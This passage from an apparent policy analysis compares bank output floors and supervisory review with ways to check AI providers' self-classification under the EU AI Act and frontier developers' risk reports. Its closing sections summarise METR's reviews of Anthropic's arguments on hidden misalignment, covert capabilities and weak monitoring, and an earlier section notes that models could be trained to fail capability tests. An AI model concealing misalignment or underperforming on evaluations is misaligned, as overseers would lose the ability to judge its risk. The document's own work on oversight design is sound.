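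A better answer key would come from several national authorities and independent lawyers who first classify the cases separately. Industry could comment on the classifications but should not decide them. Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026), in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*, warn that if providers choose how to quantify risk, they may engage in "risk hacking" and classify their systems too low. The same danger would arise if providers wrote the answer key.

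The experts will disagree about some cases, and the authority should not count either answer as an error in those cases. They can still reveal bias. If half the experts call a system high-risk, about half of disinterested firms should too. If 45 of 50 providers choose the lower tier, they are resolving their doubts in their own favour, even though no individual answer is clearly wrong.

Small providers could not spare much time to assess a benchmark portfolio, and a voluntary test would mostly attract careful firms. A compulsory test of a random sample of providers, with perhaps ten cases each, would be cheaper and more informative. A poor score should not change a product's tier, but it would help authorities decide whose exemptions to inspect first.

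### A benchmark for capability tiers

Developers of general-purpose models could take a similar test with one shared model. An authority would give each company's testing team the same model and the same 20 simulated networks, and ask how many the model can break into. Differences in the scores would then reflect the teams' skill and effort in drawing out the model's abilities.

The authority should compare every team with the best result rather than the median. Suppose four teams get the model into six or seven networks and a fifth gets it into 13. If the fifth team's successes are genuine, the model can get into at least 13, so the other four underestimated it. The best result gives the authority a partial answer key that bank supervisors lack, although all five teams may still have missed something.

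The authority could then set an elicitation standard that fixes the minimum number of attempts, the tools, the hours of expert work and the use of a model version that does not refuse harmful requests. Companies would apply it when they test their own models, which would make their scores easier to compare. They might stop once they met the minimum, so the authority would have to raise the standard as testers learn better methods. The test cases would have to stay secret, because a company could train its model on published ones or train it to fail them.

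Identical scores can lead to different tiers because each company writes its own scale. The authority could test this by sending every developer the same fictional test report and asking which level its safety framework assigns. For example, a report of 13 successes out of 20 would separate the frameworks that require proof of safety from those that require proof of danger. The exercise would take little time and require no access to the models. The law does not define the levels, so there is no legally correct answer, but the authority could ask independent experts which safeguards they would want for a model with those results and compare their answers with what each framework requires.

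## Output floors that limit how far a self-assessment can fall

Benchmarking can show a supervisor which firms judge risk generously, but the supervisor still has to get those firms to change their estimates. An output floor avoids that step. A bank may keep using its own model, but the result counts only down to a fixed fraction of what the regulator's standardised approach would give. The fraction is 72.5% in the Basel Committee's *Risk-based capital requirements*, so a bank's total is

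RWA = the larger of (own result) and (0.725 × standardised result)

The Committee's stated aims are to reduce excessive variation in risk-weighted assets and to make banks' capital ratios easier to compare.

### The €100 million loan with a floor

Take again the 2.5-year loan of €100 million to a large company, with a true probability of default (PD) of 1%. Suppose that the standardised risk weight is 100% and that the bank has no other business.

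| PD the bank reports | Risk weight from its model | Risk weight after the floor | Capital at 8% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 92.3% | 92.3% | €7.39 million |
| 0.75% | 82.8% | 82.8% | €6.62 million |
| 0.5% | 69.6% | 72.5% | €5.80 million |
| 0.1% | 29.7% | 72.5% | €5.80 million |

The floor does not limit a fall in the risk weight from 92.3% to 72.5%. By reporting a PD of 0.5%, the bank would save €1.82 million of capital without a floor and €1.59 million with one, so the floor removes only about an eighth of the gain. Once the reported PD is below about 0.55%, lowering it further saves no more capital.

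The real floor applies to the whole bank, so it is looser for any single portfolio. In the Basel Committee's example, a bank's total is 76 under its own approaches and 140 under the standardised ones, so the floor raises it to 101.5. One group of loans in that bank has a model result of 5 and a standardised figure of 32. If the model had given 78 instead of 45 for the bank's largest group, whose standardised figure is 80, the total would have been 109. The floor would then have had no effect, even though the smaller group's model result was still 5.

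Activities that a bank does not model create the same slack, because they count in full on both sides of the comparison. If they make up half of the bank's standardised total, the modelled loans can fall to 45% of their standardised figure before the floor binds. A separate floor for each portfolio would close this gap, but it would also catch more portfolios that are safe.

### The leverage ratio

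The output floor still depends on risk, because it is based on standardised weights that differ between, say, a mortgage and a company loan. The leverage ratio compares a bank's Tier 1 capital with its total exposures, without adjusting for risk, and the Basel minimum is 3%. At that minimum, the €100 million loan needs €3 million of Tier 1 capital, whoever the borrower is. At the output floor, it needs €4.35 million, since the risk-based minimum for Tier 1 is 6% of risk-weighted assets. Before counting the extra buffers that banks must hold, the leverage ratio is stricter than the risk-based minimum only for a bank whose average risk weight is below 50%.

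A bank cannot lower its leverage requirement by reporting a lower probability of default. But if the leverage ratio is its tightest limit, a government bond uses as much capital as a loan of the same size to a struggling restaurant chain, which gives the bank a reason to prefer the loan.

Weakening one limit also makes the other matter more. Supporters of a recent cut in the American leverage requirement for the largest banks argued that it would have little effect because the risk-based rules were strong. In *Statement on Bank Capital Proposals by Governor Michael S. Barr*, Barr (2026) objected that the Federal Reserve was now proposing to weaken those rules too. He calculated that the earlier cut made the resulting fall in Tier 1 requirements larger, by 0.6 percentage points for the biggest bank holding companies and 2.3 points for their deposit-taking subsidiaries.

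### Where the floor applies

The Basel Committee planned to start the floor at 50% in January 2023 and raise it in steps to 72.5% in January 2028. Until then, according to the BIS, supervisors may limit the floor's increase to a bank's total to 25%. In the Committee's example, this would make the total 95 instead of 101.5. The EU, the UK and the United States all missed the starting date.

The floor took effect in the EU on 1 January 2025 and is due to reach 72.5% in 2030, but the EU added temporary reliefs that start to expire between 2030 and 2033. One lets a bank use a standardised weight of 65% instead of 100% for a company without a credit rating if the bank's own model estimates the company's probability of default at 0.5% or less, so a low estimate can help to lower the floor. The floor for the €100 million loan would then be 47.1%, and the bank could use its model's 69.6%.

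EU lawmakers may loosen the rule further. PwC Legal expects the Commission to announce changes to the banking rules in the first quarter of 2027 (*The European Commission's report on banking competitiveness*, 2026). Wilkes reports that supervisors in Finland and the Netherlands are resisting the French regulator's proposal for permanent changes (*French regulator wants permanent changes to EU's output floor*, 2026). According to Walker (*Rewriting the output floor*, 2026), making the temporary reliefs permanent would cut requirements by 2033 more than any other option under discussion.

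Britain will introduce the floor on 1 January 2027 and reach the full level in 2030. The Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises British banks, argues in *PS1/26* (2026) that a floor makes competition fairer because smaller banks without models must hold standardised capital. It delayed the start by a year, partly to see what the United States would do, according to MNI's *BOE* (2025).

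The United States is taking a different approach. Its largest banks currently calculate their requirements with both models and the standardised approach and must satisfy both, which amounts to a floor of 100%. In March 2026, the agencies proposed replacing this with a single calculation based on new standardised weights. The Federal Reserve's *Proposals to Modernize the Regulatory Capital Framework* (2026) would remove the old model-based approaches to credit and operational risk. The Basel standard permits this because it does not require countries to use internal models.

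Banks could still use models for trading risk, but the standardised result would be a cap on the model's result instead of a floor. If a bank's standardised figure is 100, a model result of 120 would count as 100 and a result of 60 would count as 60. Under the Basel rule, they would count as 120 and 72.5. A bank could therefore use its model's result when it is lower than the standardised figure and disregard it when it is higher. The campaign group Better Markets (2026) objects that this part of the proposal relies more on models after they failed in the financial crisis. However, Jones Day's *U.S. Banking Agencies Propose Sweeping Overhaul Of Capital Framework Part I* (2026) puts the increase in risk-weighted assets for market risk at about 20%. With the new charges for operational risk and for changes in the creditworthiness of trading partners, the increase for trading as a whole is about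 31%, though changes to the Federal Reserve's stress tests would offset part of it. Schroeder's *Bowman* (2026) reports that Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, told Congress on 1 December that she expected a final vote by the end of the year.

Official estimates suggest that the full floor would bind a minority of banks, though a large one in Europe. The Basel Committee estimates the share at 24% of banks worldwide by 2028, up from 6% at the end of 2021 (*Basel III output floor set to bind 24% of banks*). The European Banking Authority (EBA) found that the floor constrained 21 of 51 EU banking groups. *EU banks face €500bn RWAs surge from full output floor* (Walker, 2025) puts the average rise in risk-weighted assets at 8% by 2033. Banks have time to adjust before then, and the EBA's second mandatory exercise on the whole Basel III package found that capital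 shortfalls had nearly disappeared. The floor does not necessarily bind because a bank has gamed its models, since a lender with very safe borrowers would hit it too.

### What a floor gains and what it costs

A supervisor who wants a bank to raise an estimated probability of default has to challenge one model at a time, and can seldom show that an estimate is too low until a recession arrives. Proving that the bank lowered it on purpose is even harder. With an output floor, the supervisor doesn't have to prove either. The floor limits how far the bank can reduce its capital requirement, whether the low estimate came from deceit, data from years with few defaults, or an honest mistake.

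In the German evidence, the floor would have raised risk weights most where banks were most optimistic. The typical understatement, between 22% and 29% of the PD, would turn a PD of 1% into roughly 0.75%, and the floor would not affect the resulting weight of 82.8%. But the gap was widest among the loans with the lowest PDs, where banks predicted that 0.06% would default and 0.53% did. The Basel formula turns those two figures into weights of about 22% and 71%. With a standardised weight of 100%, the floor would have required 72.5%, close to what the actual defaults implied. The match is partly luck, because those years included a deep recession.

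The floor also has its largest effect on safe loans that a bank has assessed correctly. Companies with PDs of 0.1% and 0.5% get the same 72.5%, so the capital requirement no longer reflects the difference between them. This discards useful information, since the approved models in Germany ranked borrowers better than the unapproved ones.

A bank below the floor can gain by taking more risk. Suppose it adds a €100 million loan to a company with a 5% probability of default. Its model gives the loan a weight of 150%, which would normally require €12 million of capital. But the bank's total requirement depends on the standardised result, so the loan adds only 72.5% of its standardised requirement, or €5.8 million. The incentive lasts until enough risky loans have lifted the model result above the floor. There has been little time to observe whether banks do this under the new floor, but they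 did rearrange their business around the fixed weights of 1988, as in Merton's example of the mortgage swap.

Critics also worry that a binding floor removes a bank's reason to build good models, since a better model no longer changes its requirement. American experience partly supports this. According to Jones Day, the standardised approach already determines the requirements of most of the largest American banks, and the agencies now propose to abolish the credit models it overrides. A bank would still want good estimates to set its interest rates and provisions, so it would probably keep modelling, but it might stop sharing its best work with supervisors.

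The level of the floor is a political choice. Disagreement over it delayed the Basel III agreement by a year, according to Euromoney's *Banks breathe a little sigh of relief as Basel III is completed*. Lawmakers can also lower the floor without changing the 72.5% figure by lowering the standardised weights beneath it, as the EU's relief for unrated companies does. A floor therefore moves some of the pressure from banks' models to the people who write the rules, where it is more visible.

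### A floor for legal tiers

An output floor needs a measure of risk that the firm does not control. For AI, the closest example is the Canadian government's questionnaire for its own departments, because it produces a numerical score. The deduction for good safeguards is limited, so the final score never falls below 85% of the original, but departments still supply the answers that determine both scores.

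The EU AI Act has no equivalent of Basel III's 72.5% output floor. A CV-screening tool is either high-risk or not, so a percentage floor would have no meaning. Lawmakers can still limit how far a provider's own judgment lowers its duties.

| Design | In law already? | Cost to a harmless system |
|---|---|---|
| Presume the higher tier for listed uses | Yes in the EU, but the provider can lift the presumption itself | Little now; delay if an authority had to agree first |
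| Let certain features always trigger the higher tier | Yes in the EU, for profiling | All the high-risk duties, with no exception |
| Set minimum duties for every exempt system | Yes in the EU: a written assessment and registration | The minimum, for every exempt product |
| Use a compute trigger | Yes in the EU and California, for general-purpose models | Testing and reporting for a large but weak model |

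A presumption is barely a floor if the provider can lift it alone. The Basel rules on trading are stricter. They apply different capital rules to instruments that banks hold to trade and those they hold to keep. The Basel Committee lists instruments, such as listed shares, that it presumes a bank holds for trading. The presumption stands unless the bank sends its supervisor evidence against it and obtains explicit approval.

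If the EU copied this for listed uses, the filing edition of the CV tool would count as high-risk until a national authority agreed otherwise. If the Commission has estimated the number of exempt systems correctly, one official per member state could handle the requests in about a year, but a start-up near the end of the queue might run out of money first. Automatic approval after two months of silence would protect it, though an understaffed authority would then approve almost everything. Making the exemption harder to get would also give providers more reason to claim that their products have no listed use.

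Rules that always place a product in the higher tier if it has a certain feature are easier to enforce, because an inspector can look for the feature in the software. A vendor can avoid the higher tier by removing the feature, which is usually what lawmakers intend. Such rules can also catch harmless products. A program that schedules job interviews is exempt, but if it predicted from each CV which applicants would prefer a morning slot, it would arguably be profiling them and become high-risk.

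Minimum duties do little to reduce the incentive to under-classify unless they are expensive. The small firm in the earlier example, with a highest fine of €60,000 and a saving of €40,000, gains from under-classification if the chance of detection is below 40%. Extra duties costing €5,000 would cut the saving to €35,000 and lower the break-even chance only to 37%. Lowering it to 10% would take minimum duties costing about €33,000, which would nearly abolish the exemption for the harmless products it is meant for. Light duties are useful mainly for the evidence they produce. For example, publishing a paragraph of reasons for the classification costs little and makes detection more likely.

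A compute trigger is the closest equivalent to a banking output floor, because the regulator sets it and a developer cannot argue its way below the threshold on its own. It does not work for CV-screening tools, which can rank applicants with a model too small to reach the threshold.

### Applying the banking reforms to frontier AI

Mehta's proposal for AI companies' internal models includes the most direct adaptation of the output floor. A company could lower its measured risk by choosing favourable scores for autonomy and reach, the two factors between 0 and 1 that multiply a model's training compute, so Mehta adds three safeguards. Any trained evaluator could use standard tables to assign the scores. Companies would disclose both their own result and the one from the tables. Outside auditors would have the right to check the scores, with penalties for material misreporting.

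Suppose a company trains a model with 10^26 operations and scores it 0.5 for autonomy and 0.2 for reach. Multiplying these gives 1.0 × 10^25. If the standard tables give 0.8 and 0.4, the standard result is 3.2 × 10^25, over three times as high. With a floor of 72.5%, as in banking, the company would have to use 2.3 × 10^25. Even without a floor, anyone who saw both results would know which scores to ask about.

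Other parts of the design also limit gaming. A company could not lower its requirements by testing less, because fewer hours of expert testing would raise them. Hours would count for more if the testers were independent and had full access to the model. In Mehta's illustrative weights, an hour with access only to the model's public interface counts one-fifth as much as an hour with full access. A highly capable model would also keep a minimum score for reach, so a company could not report almost no risk just because the model was currently isolated.

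The autonomy score measures a model against the most autonomous system in the industry, so a new rival can lower an older model's score without making that model any safer. If the leading system became twice as autonomous on the chosen scale, a model's score would fall from 0.8 to 0.4 and its measured risk would halve. Mehta considers this appropriate for monitoring the whole industry, but for a single company the formula itself would cause scores to drift downward. Tables alone would not prevent this, but tables that tied scores to fixed abilities, such as working unsupervised for a day, would.

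Mehta does not test the scheme and concedes that capability, unlike a bank's assets, has no balance sheet for an auditor to check. The proposal starts as a voluntary pilot, and the American agencies it names have no power to demand the reports. A floor based on poor tables could also give false assurance.

Dual disclosure would be the easiest of these ideas to transfer to the EU register. A provider could answer a short official checklist, for example on whether the product scores, ranks or filters people, and the register would show the result beside the tier the provider chose. The provider would still decide the tier, but inspectors could start with products whose chosen tier differs from the checklist result.

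## Supervisory challenge of a firm's own assessment

In supervisory challenge, an official examines a firm's estimate and can order changes. This takes much more labour than an output floor, and it works only if the official is competent and willing to reject the estimate.

### How a bank supervisor challenges a model

In the EU, a bank needs its supervisor's permission to use an internal model to calculate its capital requirement. It must already have used a broadly similar rating system in its own business for at least three years. Inspectors can then visit the bank, trace individual loans from the files into the calculation and question the people who built the model.

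The EU's capital requirements directive requires supervisors to review each bank's models at least every three years, and banks need new approval for any material change to a model. If a supervisor finds a serious weakness, it can set a deadline for correcting the model and impose a capital add-on in the meantime. If the bank does not produce a credible plan, the supervisor can limit or withdraw its permission to use the model, and the affected loans go back to the standardised approach.

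Suppose inspectors find that the bank with the €100 million loan left the recession years out of its data when it estimated a probability of default (PD) of 0.5%. They order it to multiply the estimate by 1.5 until it has rebuilt the model. The PD becomes 0.75%, and the capital requirement rises from €5.57 million to €6.62 million. If the rebuilt model gives a PD of 1%, the requirement becomes €7.39 million. The output floor alone would have raised it only to €5.80 million.

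The add-on also gives the bank a reason to act quickly, because delay now costs it money. Withdrawing permission is a harsher penalty but harder to use, because it could sharply raise the capital requirement of a bank that is already short of capital. Those banks also have the least reliable estimates. A supervisor who fears causing a bank to fail has a reason to accept a weak explanation.

### The ECB's review of approved models

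When the ECB took over direct supervision of the euro area's largest banks in November 2014, it inherited internal models that national authorities had approved, each following its own practice. In early 2016, the ECB and those authorities launched the Targeted Review of Internal Models. According to the news site Regulation Tomorrow (2021), the review was meant to check that the models met legal requirements and gave reliable, comparable results, and to make supervisors' practices more alike.

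The ECB (2021) reported that inspectors made more than 5,000 findings in 200 on-site investigations at 65 banks, an average of 25 per investigation. About a third of the findings had a material effect on a bank's capital requirement, governance or risk management. According to the ECB's answers to common questions, inspectors found serious weaknesses in the estimates of loss given default (LGD) in almost every investigation of a credit risk model. Banks also differed most on LGD estimates in the Basel Committee's 2013 exercise.

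The ECB ordered corrections with binding deadlines, and the risk-weighted assets calculated by the investigated models rose by 12%, or about €275 billion. This implies a total of roughly €2.3 trillion before the increase. At the 8% minimum, the increase required about €22 billion of extra capital. GlobalCapital's *ECB* reported that banks' core capital ratios fell by 0.71 percentage points.

According to the ECB, the banks held more risk than they had estimated. The 12% is close to the German correction of 12.5% to 17.5% for the median company loan, but the figures measure different things, so the resemblance may be a coincidence. The ECB could not inspect every approved model, so it chose the topics that it thought contributed most to unwarranted differences between banks. The 12% is therefore weak evidence about the models it did not inspect. GlobalCapital noted that the review may have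 brought forward part of the effect of the final Basel III rules.

Corrections that only raise capital requirements also do not prove that banks erred only toward holding too little capital, because inspectors look for risk estimates that are too low and seldom order an overly cautious bank to hold less. The review is better evidence about supervision than about motive, because a second supervisor with the same rulebook found much to correct in models that national authorities had approved.

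### Strict and lenient supervisors

Some of that difference may come from who the supervisor is. *Supranational Supervision* (Haselmann, Singla and Vig, 2022) used the move to ECB supervision as a natural experiment, because the largest banks changed supervisor while smaller ones stayed with their national authority. Many companies borrowed from both kinds of bank, and for loans to the same company, banks under the ECB had to hold more capital than those under national supervision. National supervisors had also treated larger banks more leniently, and the ECB removed that advantage.

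Central supervision also had drawbacks. The banks' risk estimates became less informative about individual borrowers. Some of the riskiest lending moved to the smaller banks, so stricter supervision of part of a market can shift risk to the rest of it.

The United States offers a cleaner comparison, because federal and state examiners alternate at many state-chartered banks on a timetable the banks do not choose. Both rate the banks from 1 (best) to 5 under the same rules. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal et al., 2014) found that federal examiners downgraded banks almost twice as often as state examiners did, and that state examiners then reversed some of the downgrades. Banks reported worse loans and higher capital ratios when a federal examiner was in charge, so they evidently adjusted their figures depending on who was examining them.

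More banks failed where state regulators were more lenient relative to federal ones. Agarwal and colleagues attribute the difference in leniency mainly to the greater weight that state regulators put on the local economy, and partly to their smaller resources. They found no support for the explanation that examiners go easy on banks they hope to work for.

A national AI authority could have the same incentive if a large local employer sells a borderline product. The American timetable suggests an inexpensive way to test for this. Two countries' authorities could separately evaluate the same exempted systems, and the Commission could check whether one overturns exemptions much less often than the other.

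### Challenging an AI provider's exemption

A provider needs no approval to use the Article 6(3) filter, so authorities normally see its reasoning only after the product is on sale. They may ask for the provider's written assessment without giving a reason, and the European Union kept this power when it shortened the register entry.

Article 80, which the Digital Omnibus left unchanged, sets out the next steps. If an authority has sufficient reason to think that an exempted system is high-risk, it evaluates the classification against the filter's conditions and the Commission's guidelines. If it concludes that the system is high-risk, it must order the provider to comply and can set a deadline. If the system is also on sale in other countries, the authority informs those countries and the Commission.

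If the provider misses the deadline, the authority can fine it and restrict the product or take it off the market. Other countries and the Commission then have three months to object. If none does, the measure counts as justified and applies across the EU. The fine for deliberate circumvention applies even if the provider then complies on time.

Suppose a company registers the version of its CV tool that ranks applicants as exempt, and its written assessment describes the tool as a filing system. An authority that had only the document might accept it, but EU market surveillance rules let authorities buy a product under a cover identity and test it. If the purchased copy ranks applicants, the company will struggle to call its assessment a mistake. A rival that openly describes its ranking feature but argues unconvincingly that ranking is preparatory work would have to comply, but would probably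 escape the fine. Article 80 therefore gives providers a reason to write honest assessments even when their legal arguments are bad.

The procedure is weaker than its banking counterpart in one respect. A bank can face a capital add-on while it repairs a faulty model, whereas the CV tool may keep ranking applicants until the deadline. To stop the tool sooner, an authority has to use separate powers over products that present a risk.

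Article 80 does not cover a company that claims its product was never on the list. The authority then has to find the unregistered product and rely on its general powers, such as those over high-risk products that lack the required declaration or registration.

### Which authority does the checking

National authorities handle most of this work, and many countries appointed theirs late. The amending regulation does not specify how many of the 27 countries were late, and it sets no minimum number of staff. Governments must report to the Commission every two years on their authorities' funding and staff. The next report is due in August 2027, four months before the duties for listed uses begin, leaving little time to hire staff.

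The Digital Omnibus moved part of the supervision to the Commission's AI Office. The office now has exclusive responsibility for AI systems whose provider, or another company in the same group, also developed the underlying general-purpose model. It is also responsible for systems built into the very large online platforms and search engines that the EU has designated. Even in these cases, national authorities remain responsible for some areas, including critical infrastructure, regulated products, the administration of justice, and systems provided by the police or, in some cases, banks.

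The AI Office supervises a recruitment tool that a large AI company builds on its own model, but a national authority supervises the same tool if a start-up builds it on that model. The start-up is more likely to under-classify the tool, yet it remains under the authorities that are furthest behind.

The AI Office has the powers of a national authority over the systems it supervises, including those in Article 80, and several more detailed ones. Its officials can enter business premises in the EU, copy records, question staff and seal rooms. It can order a company to provide access to a system and explain how the system works, and it can appoint outside auditors. Companies that obstruct it risk daily penalties of up to 5% of their average daily income or turnover.

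The office can also impose the Act's ordinary fines for breaching any applicable provision. For national authorities, the Act ties those fines to a list of provisions that omits the duty to register an exempted system, so the fine for skipping registration depends on national law. This is odd, because registration is the main way authorities find the exemptions they are supposed to check.

National authorities can ask the AI Office to look into a system that the Office supervises, and the Office must say within four months whether it will act. It may recover the full cost of its work from a company, but only after finding that the company broke the rules, so the Commission must fund the staff for the first inspections in advance.

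### How many exempted systems to check

Supervisors can ask for every exempted provider's written assessment, but they cannot test every product. Suppose a share r of the exempted systems in a large register are really high-risk. The chance that a randomly chosen system is correctly exempt is 1 − r, and the chance that n of them are all correctly exempt is (1 − r)^n. For a 95% chance of finding at least one wrong exemption, that figure must be no more than 5%, which gives

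n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − r)

For small values of r, this is roughly 3 / r. If one exemption in ten is wrong, the authority needs 29 checks.

A smaller register needs fewer checks because each correct exemption the authority rules out after checking raises the share of wrong ones among the rest. The table includes a register of 60 because the Commission's estimate works out to about 55 companies with exempted systems per country.

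| Wrongly exempt | Checks in a large register | Checks in a register of 60 |
|---|---|---|
| 20% (12 in 60) | 14 | 12 |
| 10% (6 in 60) | 29 | 23 |
| 5% (3 in 60) | 59 | 38 |
| 1.7% (1 in 60) | 179 | 57 |

At a week per product, one official could do the 23 checks in about half a year, and each provider would have a 38% chance of selection. For the smallest firm in the earlier break-even calculation, under-classification became unprofitable at a detection rate of 40%, so these checks would come close to deterring it if the authority imposed the highest fine. They would not deter a firm that expected a warning.

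The formula assumes officials always recognise wrong exemptions. If they catch only 70% of wrong exemptions, a true rate of 10% appears to be 7%, and the number of checks needed for a large register rises from 29 to 42. An authority that reads only the written assessments will probably catch fewer than one that also tests the software, because a provider can describe a product misleadingly.

Article 80 requires sufficient reason before a full evaluation, and random selection alone does not provide one. The authority can first request the written assessments of a random sample of providers, which needs no suspicion, and compare them with the providers' public marketing. It can then open an evaluation wherever the two don't match. Article 80 also allows "appropriate checks" that draw on the register, which may permit more, though a provider could contest how far such checks can go.

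If 59 checks in a large register find nothing wrong, the authority can be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of the exemptions are wrong, but it cannot conclude that none are.

Measuring the rate takes many more checks than detecting a problem. To estimate a rate near 10% to within five percentage points, an authority with a large register would need about 139 checks. Few countries will have that many exempted systems, but they could pool their results. If each of the 27 countries checked 29 systems, the total of 783 would give an EU estimate to within about two points, after weighting for the size of each register. Repeating this each year would also detect a rise from 10% to 15% between two years about four times in five, which takes roughly 690 checks in each year.

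### METR's reviews of a frontier developer

The most detailed public challenges to a frontier developer's assessment of its own models have come from METR, a nonprofit evaluator with no legal powers. Several concern Anthropic, which regularly publishes reports on the risks of its models. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argues among other things that there is a low risk from misalignment, meaning a model pursuing aims its developers did not intend. The argument rests on eight claims. The first is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, and later ones are that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely and that safeguards would probably limit the harm.

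In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from the internal version of the report, without testing the models, and called their review "relatively lightweight". Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the level of risk. They agreed mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and gave much less credit to the safeguards or the alignment training.

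They also judged the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

The situation resembles one in bank supervision. Suppose a bank correctly reports a probability of default of 0.5%, but its method would have produced 0.5% for almost any group of borrowers. The capital requirement is right for now, but the supervisor would still order the bank to rebuild the model. METR, by contrast, could only publish its opinion. Its main reason for agreeing with Anthropic will also weaken as models become more capable, and Anthropic would then have to rely on the parts of its argument that METR found inadequate.

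A second review comes closer to challenging a tier. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low. However, METR thought it plausible that those models had crossed the company's own early warning threshold for automated research. Anthropic's report lists an updated threshold for the automation of AI research among the changes to its safety policy, so an outside reviewer has to check the threshold as well as the model. METR's finding does not prove under-classification, but it shows that an outsider can doubt a rating while accepting the developer's overall conclusion.

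In a May review of Anthropic's February report, METR (2026) also found that the company had not adequately supported its conclusion that catastrophic risk from automated research was very low.

### Access, pay and the right to publish

METR's access and what it could publish changed from one review to the next. In September, METR (2026) assessed Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release, relying mostly on information Anthropic supplied. In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on much deeper access.

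| Review in 2026 | What METR could use | Anthropic's control over the text |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5.1, September | Scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire, an interview and ten business days of testing | Could review and edit the summary, which METR then approved |
| Misalignment, October | The internal risk report | Could veto or redact; did neither |
| Research acceleration, November | Extensive non-public data | Could redact non-public information; removed most of the evidence METR found most informative |

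METR had deeper access for the November assessment, but the assessment was also more heavily redacted, so readers can check less of its reasoning. Anthropic said the redactions were meant to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. This is plausible, but outsiders cannot test it. METR kept the right to say that Anthropic had redacted material and whether its findings depended on that material, and it listed the kinds of evidence it could and could not discuss.

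Bank supervisors also keep most of their findings secret, including the American ratings that Agarwal and colleagues studied, but they can still order a bank to act. METR's influence comes almost entirely from what it publishes, so a redaction weakens it much more than it would weaken the ECB. If a developer could also hide that it had redacted anything, readers could not tell a thorough review from one with important findings removed.

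The terms of access have improved. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published in October, announced that a METR team would get access like that of employees and would publish its results. It also said that evaluators should hold no equity in the firm they assess. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team's six members have company equipment and desks.

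Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has compared such embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026) rejects the comparison, arguing that METR has too few staff, has only the authority Anthropic allows it, and is too close to the company. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. The point about authority is the strongest, because a bank cannot remove its supervisor. The charge of closeness is harder to assess, because METR has published conclusions that Anthropic is unlikely to have welcomed.

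The usual worry about private auditors is money, and an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat shows why. Factories there had to commission yearly pollution audits from auditors they chose and paid themselves. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, randomly divided 473 plants into two groups, one of which kept this system. For the other, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had independent engineers repeat some of the measurements. In the second year, the researchers also paid these auditors for accuracy.

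Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in their smoke, when the true figure was 59%. Many of the false readings fell just below the limit, much as an AI provider might describe its product as stopping just short of ranking. The new arrangement cut false reports of compliance by about 80%, and the plants under it then reduced their pollution. Because the researchers changed several things together, the experiment does not show how much of the improvement came from pay and how much from assignment or repeat measurements.

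METR already meets the condition on pay. It is funded by donations, refuses money from AI companies and cannot accept gifts from employees of frontier developers, although it uses large amounts of free computing from the companies it studies. It does not meet the other two conditions, because Anthropic chose METR and can end the arrangement, and nobody routinely repeats METR's work.

Under the AI Act, the Commission can appoint independent experts to evaluate a general-purpose model on its behalf. It could assign these experts to developers by lot, pay them from a common fund and ask a second team to repeat a few of the tests. METR would be an obvious candidate, since it already has a small contract to advise the AI Office on assessing the risk of losing control of AI systems. If appointed, it would have to accept that someone else decides which company it examines.
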